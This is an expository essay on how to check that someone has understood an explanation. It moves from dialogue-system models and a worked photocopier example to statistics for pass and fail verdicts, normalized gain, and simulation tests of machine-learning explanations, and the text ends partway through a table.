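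Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the examination as the explainer's way of telling whether the explainee really understands or only thinks or claims he does. Walton follows Scriven in choosing questions that Bob can't answer just by repeating Arlene's instructions.

Miller also reports Walton's closing rule, which lets Bob and the explainer end the conversation for "practical reasons". Without it, Bob could ask for another explanation each time he fails to follow the last one, and the conversation might never end.

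Accounts of the system differ on who controls the closing stage, the examination. In Miller's account, the explainer uses it to check on the explainee. But Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, write that the explainee governs its rules. If Bob alone could start the examination, he would probably skip it whenever he felt sure he had understood, so Arlene must be able to start it after he says "I see".

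### What a commitment store records

Many formal dialogue systems keep a running record of the statements each participant has accepted. The philosopher Charles Hamblin called this record a commitment store. It contains what a participant has said, what he has agreed to, and whatever clearly follows from either. In an example of Walton's, Bob orders a hamburger in a diner and is then committed to paying, even though nobody has mentioned money. A participant can also take back a commitment, but may then have to give up others that imply it.

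In 2004, Walton proposed that a participant's store, the set of statements he has accepted, could serve as the model of what he understands at any point in a dialogue. One advantage is that anyone who heard the conversation can check the store, whereas nobody else can check how a participant feels. But what someone accepts can differ from what he understands. If he agrees that "the dorf plimmed", that statement is in his store even though he doesn't know what it means. A historian who understands the phlogiston theory but rejects it doesn't have it in his store.

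The rule about consequences makes the store even less useful as a model of understanding. Suppose Bob agrees with everything Arlene told him about the settings. It follows that 1→2 will leave out the backs of a two-sided handout, so Bob is committed to that as well. But Arlene wants to find out whether he can work this out for himself, and she can't learn that from the store, because it contains the conclusion whether or not he has drawn it.

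Arlene can still use such records. A list of what she told Bob lets her check that a question is new, and a list of what he has said helps her notice when he contradicts himself. Caminada's *On the formalization Socratic dialogue* studies conversations in which sharp questions more or less force a person to commit himself, as in the philosophy of Socrates or the cross-examination of witnesses. If Bob says that 1→2 reads only the front of each sheet, and then chooses it to copy both sides of a handout, Arlene knows where to look for the gap. She learns less from consistent answers, because a person who only repeats what she told him will be consistent too.

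### Bex and Walton's flow chart

Bex and Walton (2011), in *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue*, propose a system for conversations that mix explaining with arguing. Five of its ten moves belong to arguing: a participant can claim something, argue for it, challenge it, concede it or retract it. The other five belong to explaining:

- asking for an explanation
- giving an explanation
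- admitting that one can't explain
- saying that one understands
- saying that one doesn't understand

A participant can ask for an explanation only of something both participants are committed to. After every explanation, the explainee must say whether he understands it.

This last rule keeps an explainer from continuing without hearing that her listener is lost. But his answer is only the kind that tutors get when they ask "Okay?". It doesn't even change his commitment store, because participants become committed only to what they claim, argue, explain or concede, and saying "I understand" is none of these.

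Another rule could prevent an explanation when the explainee has misunderstood. A participant may explain something only if she has an "explanation scheme" for it and the other participant doesn't. A scheme is a general pattern of how things go, such as what normally happens when someone eats at a restaurant. If Bob has a mistaken scheme for two-sided copying, then on a literal reading of the rule, he isn't allowed to ask about it and Arlene isn't allowed to explain it, only to argue with him.

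Bex and Walton draw the process as a flow chart. The explainee asks a why-question, and the explainer answers with a story, which here means any connected account of what happened. The explainee finds something in the story that doesn't make sense, and the explainer accounts for that too. If the explainee accepts the explanation, the conversation stops. If not, he probes deeper and they move to an examination dialogue, which ends with the story either holding up or being refuted.

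So the examination appears to start only when the explainee is dissatisfied, and it tests the story rather than the explainee. Bex and Walton's comments on the chart support this reading. They call examination a way to evaluate an explanation, and say that a questioner can attack inconsistencies in someone's earlier replies to test how trustworthy that person is, for example as a witness.

Walton's own system from the same year aims instead to find out whether the explainee now understands. The chart has no step for checking this. Suppose Bob thinks that 1→2 is the setting for every two-sided copy. Nothing in Arlene's explanation strikes him as odd, so he says that he understands. Under the chart, the conversation then ends without Arlene asking him the question he needs. But an examination would begin if a colleague understood everything and wanted to know how Arlene could be so sure.

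Bex and Walton were mainly trying to distinguish arguments from explanations. Testing a story is often worthwhile. For example, a detective who explains a suspicious death should expect hard questions about the evidence. But a listener can misunderstand a true story even when every question about it has been answered well, so a conversation may need to test both the story and the listener's understanding.

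Bex and Walton also use examination to clarify what a question means. In one of their examples, Allen wants the city to protect its old warehouses for their architectural value, and Beth asks why they are so valuable. She may doubt that they are, or she may accept it and want to understand the reason. Bex and Walton would have someone examine Beth to find out which she meant. This examines the person who asked for the explanation, but only about her question.

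### How explanations end in practice

People seldom seem to examine each other in ordinary conversation either. Madumal and colleagues analysed 398 explanation dialogues from journalists' interviews, chatbot conversations, question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and supreme court transcripts. They found no examination stage, and the closest thing to it was the explainee saying that he had understood. In five of the six types of dialogue they compared, the dialogue most often ended with an explanation. They left commitments out of their model because they couldn't observe them in the transcripts.

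They then tried the model on 14 people playing *Ticket to Ride*, a computer game about building train routes. During the game, a hidden researcher posed as a software agent that predicted the opponent's plans and explained its predictions in a chat window. The researcher followed the model when writing the messages. The model fitted 96 of the 101 dialogues. This suggests that people find it natural to talk this way, but the study didn't test whether the players understood the explanations.

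The transcripts don't show that examination is unnecessary. An interviewee has little reason to check whether the journalist has understood, and the collection contained no lessons, where examinations are most likely. Examinations may be rare even in lessons, since the tutors Graesser and colleagues recorded hardly ever set a new problem to check a student's understanding. An explainer who wants an examination will probably have to introduce it deliberately.

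### A list of what is not yet understood

Arioua and Croitoru extend Walton's system by adding an understanding store for the explainee. Despite its name, the store lists what he does not yet understand. An item goes on the list when he asks for an explanation of it and comes off when he says he understands it. The dialogue counts as successful if the list is empty at the end.

The explainee can also say which part of an explanation he doesn't understand and ask about it. In Arioua and Croitoru's example, someone asks why coal is black. He doesn't understand one part of the answer, so he asks about it, and the explainer clarifies that part. He still doesn't understand the answer as a whole, so the explainer gives a different one, which he understands.

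These nested requests show the explainer where to start when the explainee knows what is troubling him, but they don't help an explainee who has misunderstood without noticing. The dialogue ends as soon as Bob says he understands the original topic, and another rule forbids him to take that back. Arioua and Croitoru assume that he says he understands only when he is sure. They acknowledge that someone with an illusion of understanding should get a second chance, but leave this out to keep the system simple.

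They also admit that an empty list doesn't guarantee understanding, and suggest an examination dialogue as an alternative. Their general rules for switching between kinds of dialogue could allow a switch to an examination, but they only work out the switch to an argument in detail. If Bob doubts a statement in the explanation and Arlene wins the argument about it, the statement comes off the list of things he doesn't understand, although he has only accepted it.

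To avoid circular explanations, the system also forbids explaining something by referring to anything still on the list. This rule is too strict, because some processes are circular. Bex and Walton describe an overweight diabetic. The more he weighs, the more insulin his body produces, the more he eats, and the more weight he gains. If he asked about each step in turn, his doctor would eventually have to mention his weight again, which the rule forbids. Yet he needs to see that the process is circular to understand why the problem keeps getting worse.

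The list would be a much better guide to what Bob understands if an item came off only after he correctly answered a new question about it, and went back on if he later gave a wrong answer.

If Arlene makes the second change and allows items back onto the list, she loses the guarantee that the dialogue will end and has to decide for herself when to stop. Arioua and Croitoru prove that their dialogues always end if the explainer has a finite number of explanations to offer, but the proof relies partly on the rule that nobody can take back a claim to understand. Even with that rule, the dialogues can be long. If each thing has *k* explanations with *k* parts each, and the longest chain of explanations has *D* steps, the number of moves in the worst case grows in proportion to *k* to the power *D*. With *k* = 3, each extra step can triple the length. The worst case occurs when the explainee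 asks about every part of every answer and understands none of it.

### The "what?" button

Sometimes an explainee knows that he is lost but can't say where. He can't use a nested request, because that requires naming the part he doesn't follow. Alison Cawsey dealt with this problem in EDGE, an early program that explained complex subjects in conversation with a user. Walton describes its "what?" button, which served the same purpose as a baffled look. When the user clicked it, EDGE guessed what had gone wrong and tried to fix it.

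EDGE could base its guesses on a record of what the user knew and how expert the user was. Miller reports that it built this record partly by asking questions. Some had the form "Do you know X?", which a user can sincerely answer wrongly. Others had the form "What is the value of Y?", which a user can't answer correctly through confidence alone. EDGE also treated requests for clarification as signs of what the user didn't know.

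The button helps explainees who are confused and can't say why. An explainee who has misunderstood but is satisfied has no reason to click it. EDGE's own questions might reveal the misunderstanding, provided he can't find the answers in the explanation. It is unclear how well any of this worked, since the evaluation, which Miller calls anecdotal, involved only a few people and no comparison with another system.

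At about the same time, Johanna Moore and Cécile Paris built a similar program for giving advice. According to Miller, probing questions like EDGE's seemed less appropriate for that purpose. People who ask for advice may well resent a quiz. Arlene can reduce that risk by giving Bob a real copying job, so that the test looks like ordinary work.

### Arlene examines Bob

In the following conversation, Bob thinks the setting 1→2 means that the machine prints side 1, then side 2. That is easy to assume because Arlene also told him that the machine prints one page, turns the sheet over and prints the next. This mistake never causes trouble when the originals are one-sided.

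| | What happens | Kind of move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob asks how to make two-sided copies from one-sided originals. | Request for an explanation |
| 2 | Arlene tells him to put the originals in face up and choose 1→2. She explains what the numbers mean and how the machine turns the sheet over. | Explanation |
| 3 | Bob says that he understands. | Positive response |
| 4 | Arlene says she wants to check that she explained it properly. She gives him a handout of three sheets, printed on both sides, and asks for one two-sided copy. Before he presses start, he should say which setting he wants and what will come out. | Shift to examination, with a new question |
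| 5 | Bob chooses 1→2 and expects three sheets with all six pages. | Wrong answer |
| 6 | Arlene asks him what the 1 and the 2 stand for. | Question to locate the mistake |
| 7 | Bob says that the machine prints side 1 first and then side 2. | Answer that reveals the mistake |
| 8 | Arlene says that he is right about the printing, but that the numbers count sides. The first is how many sides of each original the machine reads, and the second is how many sides of each copy it prints on. | Shift back to explanation, with a repair |
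| 9 | Bob says, "Oh, I see." | Positive response |
| 10 | Arlene asks for a copy of the same handout with every page on its own sheet, so that people can write on the backs. Which setting does he need, and how many sheets will come out? | Shift to examination, with a different new question |
| 11 | Bob chooses 2→1. He expects six sheets, because the machine will read both sides of all three originals and leave the backs of the copies blank. | Correct answer, with a reason |
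| 12 | Arlene asks him to go back to the two-sided copy. | Repeat of the failed question |
| 13 | Bob chooses 2→2, and three sheets come out with all six pages. | Correct performance |
| 14 | Arlene tells him to call her if the machine shows a fault code, because she hasn't explained those. | Closing |

Under Bex and Walton's chart, and in Arioua and Croitoru's system, the conversation would have ended at move 3. Bob wouldn't have clicked a "what?" button either, because he wasn't confused. He would have kept making correct copies of one-sided originals until somebody gave him a two-sided handout. The machine would then have scanned only pages 1, 3 and 5 and printed them on two sheets, the last with a blank back.

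Arlene could have corrected him at move 6 by telling him to press 2→2. He would have learned one more setting but might have kept his mistaken idea of what the numbers mean. Instead, she asked about the numbers first and found out what she had to correct.

Bob's "Oh, I see" at move 9 is no better evidence of understanding than what he said at move 3. The next question is a good test because his old reading wouldn't lead him to the right answer. If the numbers gave the order of printing, 2→1 would mean printing side 2 before side 1, and he would have no reason to choose it for one-sided copies. He might still choose it by luck, since there are only four settings, so she also asks how many sheets will come out.

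She can ask the failed question again at move 12 because she never told him the answer, so it is still a new question.

### Who should ask the questions

Arlene is usually the best person to examine Bob. She knows what she told him, so she can tell a new question from a recall question, and she can go straight back to explaining when he gets one wrong. But she isn't neutral, because if he fails, her explanation has failed too. She may accept a vague answer too easily or supply half of it herself, as the tutors often did. It helps if Bob has to name a setting and predict the result before she reacts, and if they then run the machine to see who was right. Running the machine also helps when Arlene is mistaken, because otherwise she would mark Bob's answers right whenever he shared her mistake.

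When a lot depends on the result, someone other than the explainer should ask the questions. A hospital, for example, might not want the person who trained a nurse on a new pump to decide alone whether she can use it. The outside examiner needs the written scope and a record of what the trainer said. Without the record, he may ask questions the nurse can answer from memory, or questions the explanation gave her no way to answer. Software can also be the examiner, though it has its own problems.

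Bob could also test himself, but only with questions that occur to him. His reading of 1→2 gave him no hint that two-sided originals would be different, so he would probably have tried a longer one-sided document and become more confident in that reading.

He should be free to question Arlene too. If he asks how she knows that the scanner reads the upper side first, he is testing her story, as in Bex and Walton's examination. She can answer by copying a sheet with writing on only one side. A good objection may suggest that he has followed her, but it doesn't replace her questions to him, since people can ask for proof of almost anything without understanding it.

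### When to stop

Arlene can stop when Bob has answered, without her help, the questions that matter most for his work. She shouldn't stop at his first wrong answer, or right after correcting a mistake, when he has only said "I see" again.

If Bob keeps failing, Arlene should change the explanation instead of repeating it. Bex and Walton don't let a participant make exactly the same move twice, and Arioua and Croitoru require two replies to the same move to differ. The new explanation should differ by more than a few words. If describing the numbers hasn't worked, Arlene can put a sheet marked "front" and "back" through the machine on each setting and let Bob compare the copies.

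Sometimes no rewording will help. Walton points out that an explanation can fill only a fairly narrow gap in what someone understands. If the two parties share too little knowledge, the explanation either fails or needs so much background that it becomes very long. If Bob had never used a photocopier and didn't know what an original was, Arlene would do better to start there than to explain the settings a fourth time.

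It is sensible to limit the number of repairs in advance, for example to two different ones for the same mistake. After that, she can write the four settings on a card and tape it to the machine, or ask a colleague to try explaining them. Bob will be able to copy the handouts with the card, but that won't show that he understands the settings any better. If she has to stop because his meeting starts in five minutes, she should not count his final "I see" as a pass, since he failed the last question.

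## From answers to a verdict

Suppose the office puts Bob in charge of the photocopier, so he has to handle all 192 copying jobs it can do. Arlene explains the machine and gives him 20 of the jobs, and he gets 18 right. She wants to conclude that he understands the machine and that he learned this from her, but she needs separate evidence for each conclusion. Bob may fail many of the jobs she didn't give him, or he may be good at all of them because he ran a print room in his last job.

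### From 20 answers to the whole scope

Leyton-Brown and Shoham give every answer a mark from 0 to 1. They say that someone understands a subject if his average mark over the whole scope reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7, and he almost never gives a ridiculous answer, which is one that gets a 0. They suggest a limit of about one ridiculous answer in a thousand rather than none, because people who understand a subject have occasional lapses too. If Bob says that a job will take eight sheets of paper when it takes seven, he has made an ordinary mistake. If he says four hundred, Arlene will wonder whether he has any idea how the machine works.

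Arlene could be certain of Bob's average score only if she gave him all 192 jobs. But if she draws 20 at random, she can work out how far his average on those is likely to be from his average on all 192. She can't do this if she picks the jobs herself, since she may favour the ones she explained best.

She starts by asking how often Bob would do this well by luck if he could do fewer of the jobs. If he could do only 60% of them, he would get 18 or more out of 20 right about 0.4% of the time. At 70% it would happen 3.5% of the time, and at 72% about 5%. So Arlene can be 95% confident that he can do at least about 72% of the jobs. A tester who always reasons this way will set the figure too high at most one time in 20. Even 20 out of 20 would only raise the figure to 86%.

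This calculation assumes that every answer is either right or wrong. Leyton-Brown and Shoham use a more cautious formula that also allows part marks, and it gives about 67% for the same result. If the passing grade is 70%, Bob passes under Arlene's calculation, but under their formula she would have to ask more questions.

Their procedure can conclude that the person understands, that he doesn't, or that more questions are needed. If Arlene wants 95% confidence either way, she passes someone with 18 or more right answers out of 20, fails someone with 10 or fewer, and asks more questions if the score is from 11 to 17. A score of 15 isn't enough to pass, even though 75% is above the passing grade, because someone who could do only 65% of the jobs would get 15 or more right about a quarter of the time.

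Ridiculous answers are harder to rule out because they are rare. If Bob gives none in 20 questions, he might still give them up to 14% of the time, since someone with that rate has about a 5% chance of giving none in 20. Arlene would need 59 questions without a ridiculous answer to bring that upper limit below 5%, and about 3,000 to bring it below one in a thousand. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's rule of thumb is 1,000 questions for the average mark and 10,000 for ridiculous answers, and they admit that no school test can be that long.

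With people, then, it usually makes more sense to ask directly about the worst mistakes. A nurse who worries that her patient will take aspirin with his blood-thinning tablets should ask him about it rather than wait for the question to come up in a random sample. She should keep his answer separate from the random sample, though, because it doesn't show how he would do on the rest of the scope.

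Guessing matters too when the questions are multiple choice. Someone who guesses on ten questions with four options each will get 2.5 right on average, and 6 or more about 2% of the time. A score of 6 from one person is therefore fairly good evidence that they weren't just guessing. But if 30 people all guess, there is a 45% chance that at least one of them gets 6 or more, so a tester shouldn't treat the best score in a large group as if it were the only one.

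### What an explained answer adds

Leyton-Brown and Shoham think that a tester can ask fewer questions if people explain their answers, because an explanation can describe a procedure that also settles many questions nobody asked. In their example, half the questions in a scope are about multiplication and half are about literature. If someone shows a reliable procedure for multiplying, the tester can ask only about literature after that. Each literature question then narrows the uncertainty about the average mark as much as four questions drawn from the whole scope would. When the tester is estimating how often someone gives ridiculous answers, each literature question counts for about two.

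This saving requires the tester to assume both that the person used the procedure he described and that he would apply it correctly to every question it covers. Bob could find the right setting by trial and error and then recite Arlene's rule about the numbers on the settings. Or he could follow the rule on ordinary jobs but forget it when he is also thinking about staples. Leyton-Brown and Shoham call the second assumption the more optimistic one. They also insist on an unambiguous procedure, such as a calculation or a lookup table, because an explanation can sound convincing and still be worthless.

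So Arlene shouldn't give Bob full credit for every job his rule covers. She can test him on two or three where the rule gives a surprising answer, and if he gets those right, use her remaining questions on something else.

### Reading mixed results

Suppose Bob gets 9 out of 10 recall questions right but only 3 out of 12 new questions with four options each. Guessing would get 3 right on average. If the new questions were fair, Bob probably remembers the explanation but can't use it. Arlene should check that they were fair by giving them to a colleague who knows the machine well, or by looking for questions that require facts she never told Bob. The test was also small, so someone who would get half of such questions right in the long run would still get 3 or fewer out of 12 about 7% of the time.

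A score well below the guessing level suggests a mistaken idea, because people who don't know the answers spread their guesses across the options. Bob's earlier belief that the numbers give the order of printing would lead him to choose the same wrong option repeatedly. On physics tests whose wrong options come from interviews with students, people with mistaken ideas about motion can also do worse than chance. A tester should look at which wrong answers someone chose as well as how many.

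If Bob does badly on the recall questions and well on the new ones, he may have understood the explanation and forgotten its wording, he may have already known the subject, or the new questions may be answerable by common sense. Arlene can't tell which without knowing what he could do before the explanation.

Barman and colleagues would report such results as levels. They separate questions that ask for facts, questions that ask why something happens, and questions that ask what would happen if things were different. They expect someone who can answer the last kind to manage the others, but not the reverse, and they count success on the easier kinds as a lesser degree of understanding. That seems generous to someone who can only state facts, since he may have memorised them. Still, reporting each kind separately is more useful than giving a single total. Scores of 9 out of 10 on one kind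 and 3 out of 12 on another add up to 12 out of 22, which could also describe someone who half understood everything.

### Whether the explanation made the difference

To find out whether an explanation caused someone's understanding, a tester needs to know what the person could do without it. The tester can use Barman and colleagues' pair of tests, one before the explanation and one after. Using different questions in the second test stops people from succeeding just because they looked up the answers to the first. But the new questions may happen to be easier, so the tester can write two versions of the test and have half the people take each version first.

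A rise in scores still doesn't prove that the explanation caused it. People may learn from taking the first test, or talk to a colleague before the second. Very low scores also tend to rise for purely statistical reasons. If someone guesses on ten four-option questions and gets none right, he will get 2.5 right on average when he guesses again. An explainer who teaches only the lowest scorers will therefore see some improvement even if her explanation is useless.

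A comparison group deals with these problems. Suppose Arlene divides her new colleagues into two groups by drawing lots, explains the photocopier to only one of them, and tests both groups twice. These are invented results:

| | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained group | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Unexplained group | 40% | 50% | 10 points |

The 10 points in the group that got no explanation came from something else, and the group that got the explanation presumably benefited from it about equally. That leaves 20 points to attribute to the explanation.

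She can trust the 20 points more if the groups are larger. If each person's rise typically differs from their group's average by about 20 points, then with 50 people in each group the true effect is probably between 12 and 28 points. With 10 people in each group, it could be anywhere from 1 to 39. *Introduction of interactive learning into French university physics classrooms* (2013) reports a real case of this problem, in which students in interactive classes improved on average more than twice as much as the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

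The 20 points also depend on what the group that got no explanation did in the meantime. If they did nothing, the group that got one may have gained partly from spending longer with the machine or from Arlene's attention. If she wants to know whether her explanation is better than the manual, the other group should spend the same time reading the manual. If the group that heard the explanation passes it on to the others, the measured effect will be too small.

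Arlene can repeat the test later to see whether the benefit lasts. If the group that got the explanation has dropped to 60% after a month and the other group is still at 50%, 10 points of the original 20-point lead remain. Both groups have to take the later test, because either may have learned something at work. People are also less likely to rely on Arlene's wording after a delay.

This doesn't show that any particular person gained 20 points, since some may have gained 50 and others nothing. To find out whether her explanation helped one person, Arlene can use two topics instead of two groups. She tests Bob on two-sided copies and paper jams, explains only two-sided copies, and then tests him on both again. If he improves on two-sided copies but not on paper jams, her explanation is the most likely reason.

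### Normalized gain

Raw gains are hard to compare when people start from different levels, since someone who starts at 80% can't gain 30 points. Physics teachers often use the normalized gain, which is the actual gain divided by the largest possible gain:

normalized gain = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before)

In Arlene's invented experiment, the explained group gained 30 of a possible 60 points, so its normalized gain is 0.5. The unexplained group gained 10 of 60, which is 0.17.

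The measure became popular through *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods* (Hake, 1998), a survey of 62 introductory physics courses with 6,542 students. The students took multiple-choice tests of basic mechanics before and after their courses. The 14 traditional courses relied mainly on lectures and had an average normalized gain of 0.23. The other 48 made substantial use of activities that gave students immediate feedback through discussion with classmates or teachers, and they averaged 0.48. None of the traditional courses reached 0.3, but 41 of the interactive ones did.

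Hake asked teachers to send him their results rather than assigning students to courses at random, and he acknowledges that teachers are more likely to report courses that went well. Some teachers might also have taught to the test, or their students might have responded to the novelty of the method. Hake's best reply is that the difference also appeared within single institutions. In six comparisons at five institutions, each between courses that spent about the same share of time on mechanics, the gap ranged from 0.23 to 0.33. Twelve courses where interactive teaching had been routine for years averaged 0.54, so novelty doesn't seem to explain the difference. His survey is good evidence that interactive teaching can work much better than lectures, but it doesn't show how well the average interactive course does, which Hake wasn't trying to find out.

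Hake preferred normalized gain because it was almost unrelated to how much the students in a course knew at the start. But in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) analysed 89 science and mathematics courses and found that those with higher starting scores tended to have higher normalized gains, with a correlation of 0.43. Cohen's *d*, which divides the gain by the spread of the scores, showed no reliable link with starting scores. The choice of measure also affected conclusions about gender, with men benefiting more than women in 33 of 43 courses by normalized gain but in 22 by *d*.

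A group that goes from 40% to 60% and a group that goes from 60% to 80% both gain 20 points, but their normalized gains are 0.33 and 0.5. Nissen and colleagues call this a bias in favour of people who start high, which is fair if equal learning means gaining an equal number of points. But someone who thinks the last few questions are the hardest to learn might say that the second group achieved more. Neither the point gain nor the normalized gain shows which view is right, so a tester should always report the scores before and after as well.

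There are other problems:

- **Two ways to average.** A tester can calculate the gain from the group's average scores or average everyone's individual gains. Suppose one student goes from 20% to 60% and another slips from 90% to 80%. The first method gives 0.33. The second gives −0.25, because the slip counts as a gain of −1. McKagan, Sayre and Madsen (2016), in *Normalized gain*, report that most studies don't say which method they used.
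- **People who leave.** Suppose five students start at 20% and five at 60%, the weaker five drop out, and the others learn nothing. If the tester compares everyone who started with everyone who finished, the average rises from 40% to 60%, a normalized gain of 0.33. She should count only people who took both tests. McKagan and colleagues say that only about half of the gains in Hake's survey did so, and that some community colleges lose as many as half their students.
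- **Who gained.** Two classes can have the same average when everybody improved a little in one and only the weaker students improved in the other. Zu (2026), in *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial-Achievement Spectrum*, proposes ranking students by their first score and plotting how much of the total gain comes from each part of the ranking. Christman, Miller and Stewart (2024), in *Beyond Normalized Gain*, also want results that show how students with different preparation did.

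The measure still has defenders, including Coletta and Steinert (2020), in *Why normalized gain should continue to be used*, and Navarrete, Giaconi and colleagues (2024), in *Another reason why normalized gain should continue to be used*. One advantage is that blind guessing doesn't change it. Suppose the questions in Arlene's experiment had four options and people guessed whenever they didn't know the answer. A score of 40% would then mean that they knew 20% of the answers and guessed a quarter of the rest correctly, and 70% would mean that they knew 60%. Their knowledge rose by 40 points while their score rose by 30, but each rise is half of what was possible. PhysPort's *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* argues that guessing cancels out in the difference between two scores, but in this example it cancels only partly in that difference and completely in the normalized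 gain.

When two groups start at the same level, as in an ordinary test of an explanation, normalized gain adds little to the 20-point difference. It is more useful for comparing explanations given to people who started at different levels, provided the tester also reports the original scores.

### One conversation without a pre-test

Most explainers have one listener, a few minutes and no record of what he knew beforehand. Arlene can still learn something about what Bob can do now. If he were only guessing, he would have a 1 in 64 chance of answering three four-option questions correctly. If he gets a fair question wrong, there is probably a gap to fill, whatever its cause.

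Arlene usually can't show that Bob learned from her, but a failed first attempt can partly substitute for a pre-test. In their earlier examination, Bob chose the wrong setting for the two-sided handout, then chose the right one after Arlene explained the numbers without naming the setting. His first attempt shows that he couldn't do the job a few minutes earlier. He might still have guessed, since he had a one in three chance of picking correctly from the remaining settings. But in between, he also answered another new question correctly and gave the right reason, so her explanation very probably made the difference.

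It also helps if he gets something right that his experience of other machines would have led him to get wrong. If he says he didn't know something before, that is useful too, though people can forget what they knew.

An honest report of such a conversation might be that Bob did all four jobs correctly after the explanation, including two unlike her examples, and that nobody had tested him beforehand.

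### What a wrong verdict costs

A false pass means passing someone who doesn't understand the explanation, and a false fail means failing someone who does. If Arlene wrongly passes Bob, he may spoil some handouts. If she wrongly fails him, she wastes a few minutes explaining again. If the explanation is about using a hospital pump, a false pass could kill a patient, while a false fail means an extra training session.

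She can decide how sure she has to be by comparing how bad the two errors are. If a false pass is as bad as a false fail, she should pass anyone who is more likely than not to understand. If a false pass is 50 times as bad, she should pass someone only if the probability that he understands is above 50/51, or about 98%.

Suppose half of all trainees understand the pump and would answer 90% of the questions in the scope correctly, while the other half don't and would answer 60%. After a random test of 20 questions, the probability that a trainee understands depends on his score:

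| Right answers out of 20 | Probability that he understands |
|---|---|
| 15 | 30% |
| 16 | 72% |
| 17 | 94% |
| 18 | 99% |

If the two mistakes were equally bad, 16 would be enough to pass. With a false pass 50 times as bad as a false fail, the hospital should require 18. It would then fail almost a third of the trainees who understand, compared with about 4% if it required 16. Asking more questions can reduce false fails without allowing more false passes.

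These probabilities also depend on how many trainees understand the explanation. If only one in ten does, a trainee who scores 17 has about a 63% chance of having understood it, down from 94%. So the same score deserves less trust when the explanation has failed with most people.

Retesting can undo a strict standard. With a pass mark of 16, a trainee who would answer 60% of questions correctly has about a 5% chance of passing. If he learns nothing and takes five tests with fresh questions, he has a 23% chance of passing at least one. Someone who fails should get a better explanation before the next test, and the tester should count all his attempts when reporting the result.

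## When a machine explains its own output

A bank's program refuses a loan and states that the applicant hasn't been in her job long enough. The program is the explainer, the loan officer who reads this is the explainee, and the program's decision is the explanandum. A tester can mark the officer's answers the way Arlene marked Bob's, by running the program. The tester changes one line of the application, submits it again and sees what the program decides.

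For this reason, researchers usually use a simulation test, in which people predict what a machine will output on given inputs.

### How a simulation test works

Suppose a tester wants to know whether the program's explanations help loan officers understand it. She could proceed as follows:

1. She shows one group of officers 16 past applications with the program's decisions and explanations. Another group spends the same time on the same applications and decisions, without the explanations.
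2. She takes all of this away.
3. She gives both groups new applications, and altered versions of old ones, such as the refused applicant with three more years in her job. The officers have to predict every decision.
4. She runs the program on the same applications and marks the predictions against what it does, even where its decision is a bad one.
5. She compares the groups. If the officers who saw explanations get 75% right and the others get 65%, the explanations were probably worth about 10 points.

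She has to hide the explanations in step 2 because many of them reveal the output. If the explanation of a new application says that late payments cut the chance of approval to 31%, an officer can predict the refusal without understanding anything. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) points out that three earlier studies had this flaw, because people read the explanation of each case while predicting its output.

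The tester can leave an explanation in view if she asks only about an altered version of the case, because the explanation doesn't state the program's decision on that version. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which uses a trained model in place of a person, also provides explanations during the test. It argues that they add no information because they only point to parts of the input. That seems doubtful, since most readers can guess the verdict if an explanation picks out the word "dull" from a film review.

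People can also predict a machine's output by working out the right answer themselves. One of the models Hase and Bansal used was right about 83% of the time, so someone who knew all the right answers and nothing about the model would have predicted about 83% of its outputs. Hase and Bansal prevented this by choosing cases so that the model was wrong in half of them.

### Early tests with people

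In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers judged explanations by a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation. In the most demanding, real users do their actual work, such as doctors making diagnoses. In the next, ordinary people do simplified tasks. The least demanding involves no people and measures a property of the explanation, such as the number of factors it mentions.

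Simulation belongs to the middle level. In "forward simulation", people get an explanation and an input and predict the output. In "counterfactual simulation", they get an input, its output and an explanation, and say what would have to change for the machine to give a different output. Hase and Bansal changed the second task to predicting the output for an altered input, which is easier to mark. Later work, including *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), uses "counterfactual simulation" in their sense.

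Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some predicted whether a model would label a film review positive or negative, and others predicted whether a model would say that a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The study had no separate comparison group. In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples without explanations, made predictions, studied the same examples with explanations, and predicted the same outputs again. Hase and Bansal credit any improvement to the explanations, but a second look at the examples may also have helped.

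Hase and Bansal tried five kinds of explanation and collected 2,166 responses. Before seeing any explanations, students predicted about 63% of the outputs correctly for reviews and 71% for incomes. A method called LIME, which lists the features that most influenced an output and gives each a weight, raised accuracy on incomes by 11 points, give or take 9. A method that showed a similar known case raised accuracy on altered inputs by nearly 10 points, also give or take 9. No other improvement was statistically significant. The two successes are modest evidence, because Hase and Bansal report 20 comparisons, and about one in 20 would reach significance by chance if no explanation helped.

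One of their failures shows that the explanations didn't tell students how the model would respond to different wording. The model had labelled this sentence positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." A program then replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and students had to predict the new output. It became negative, but only 7 of 13 responses predicted this. One explanation had said that "bittersweet" made a positive label very likely. A student could understand that and still not know what the model would do without the word.

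The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the output. These ratings didn't track how accurate their predictions were. For reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy somewhere between a fall of 3 points and a rise of 5. Students gave one of the highest ratings to a combination of several explanations, but it improved their predictions about incomes by only 0.3 points.

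Other early results were mixed too. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a study of a model that answered questions about pictures. In that study, showing people which parts of the picture had mattered didn't help them predict the model's answers.

### Predicting a machine and working with it

People rarely need to predict a machine's output for its own sake. A loan officer, for example, needs to know when to overrule the program. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared predicting an AI's answers with making decisions with its help, using 24 pictures of food and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. In one experiment, 183 people predicted whether the AI would judge a plate to contain more than a certain percentage of fat. In the other, 102 people judged the plates themselves, and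 65 of them were given the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

Everyone who saw explanations got two kinds. One showed four similar plates, and the other listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people judging the food | 37% | 63% |
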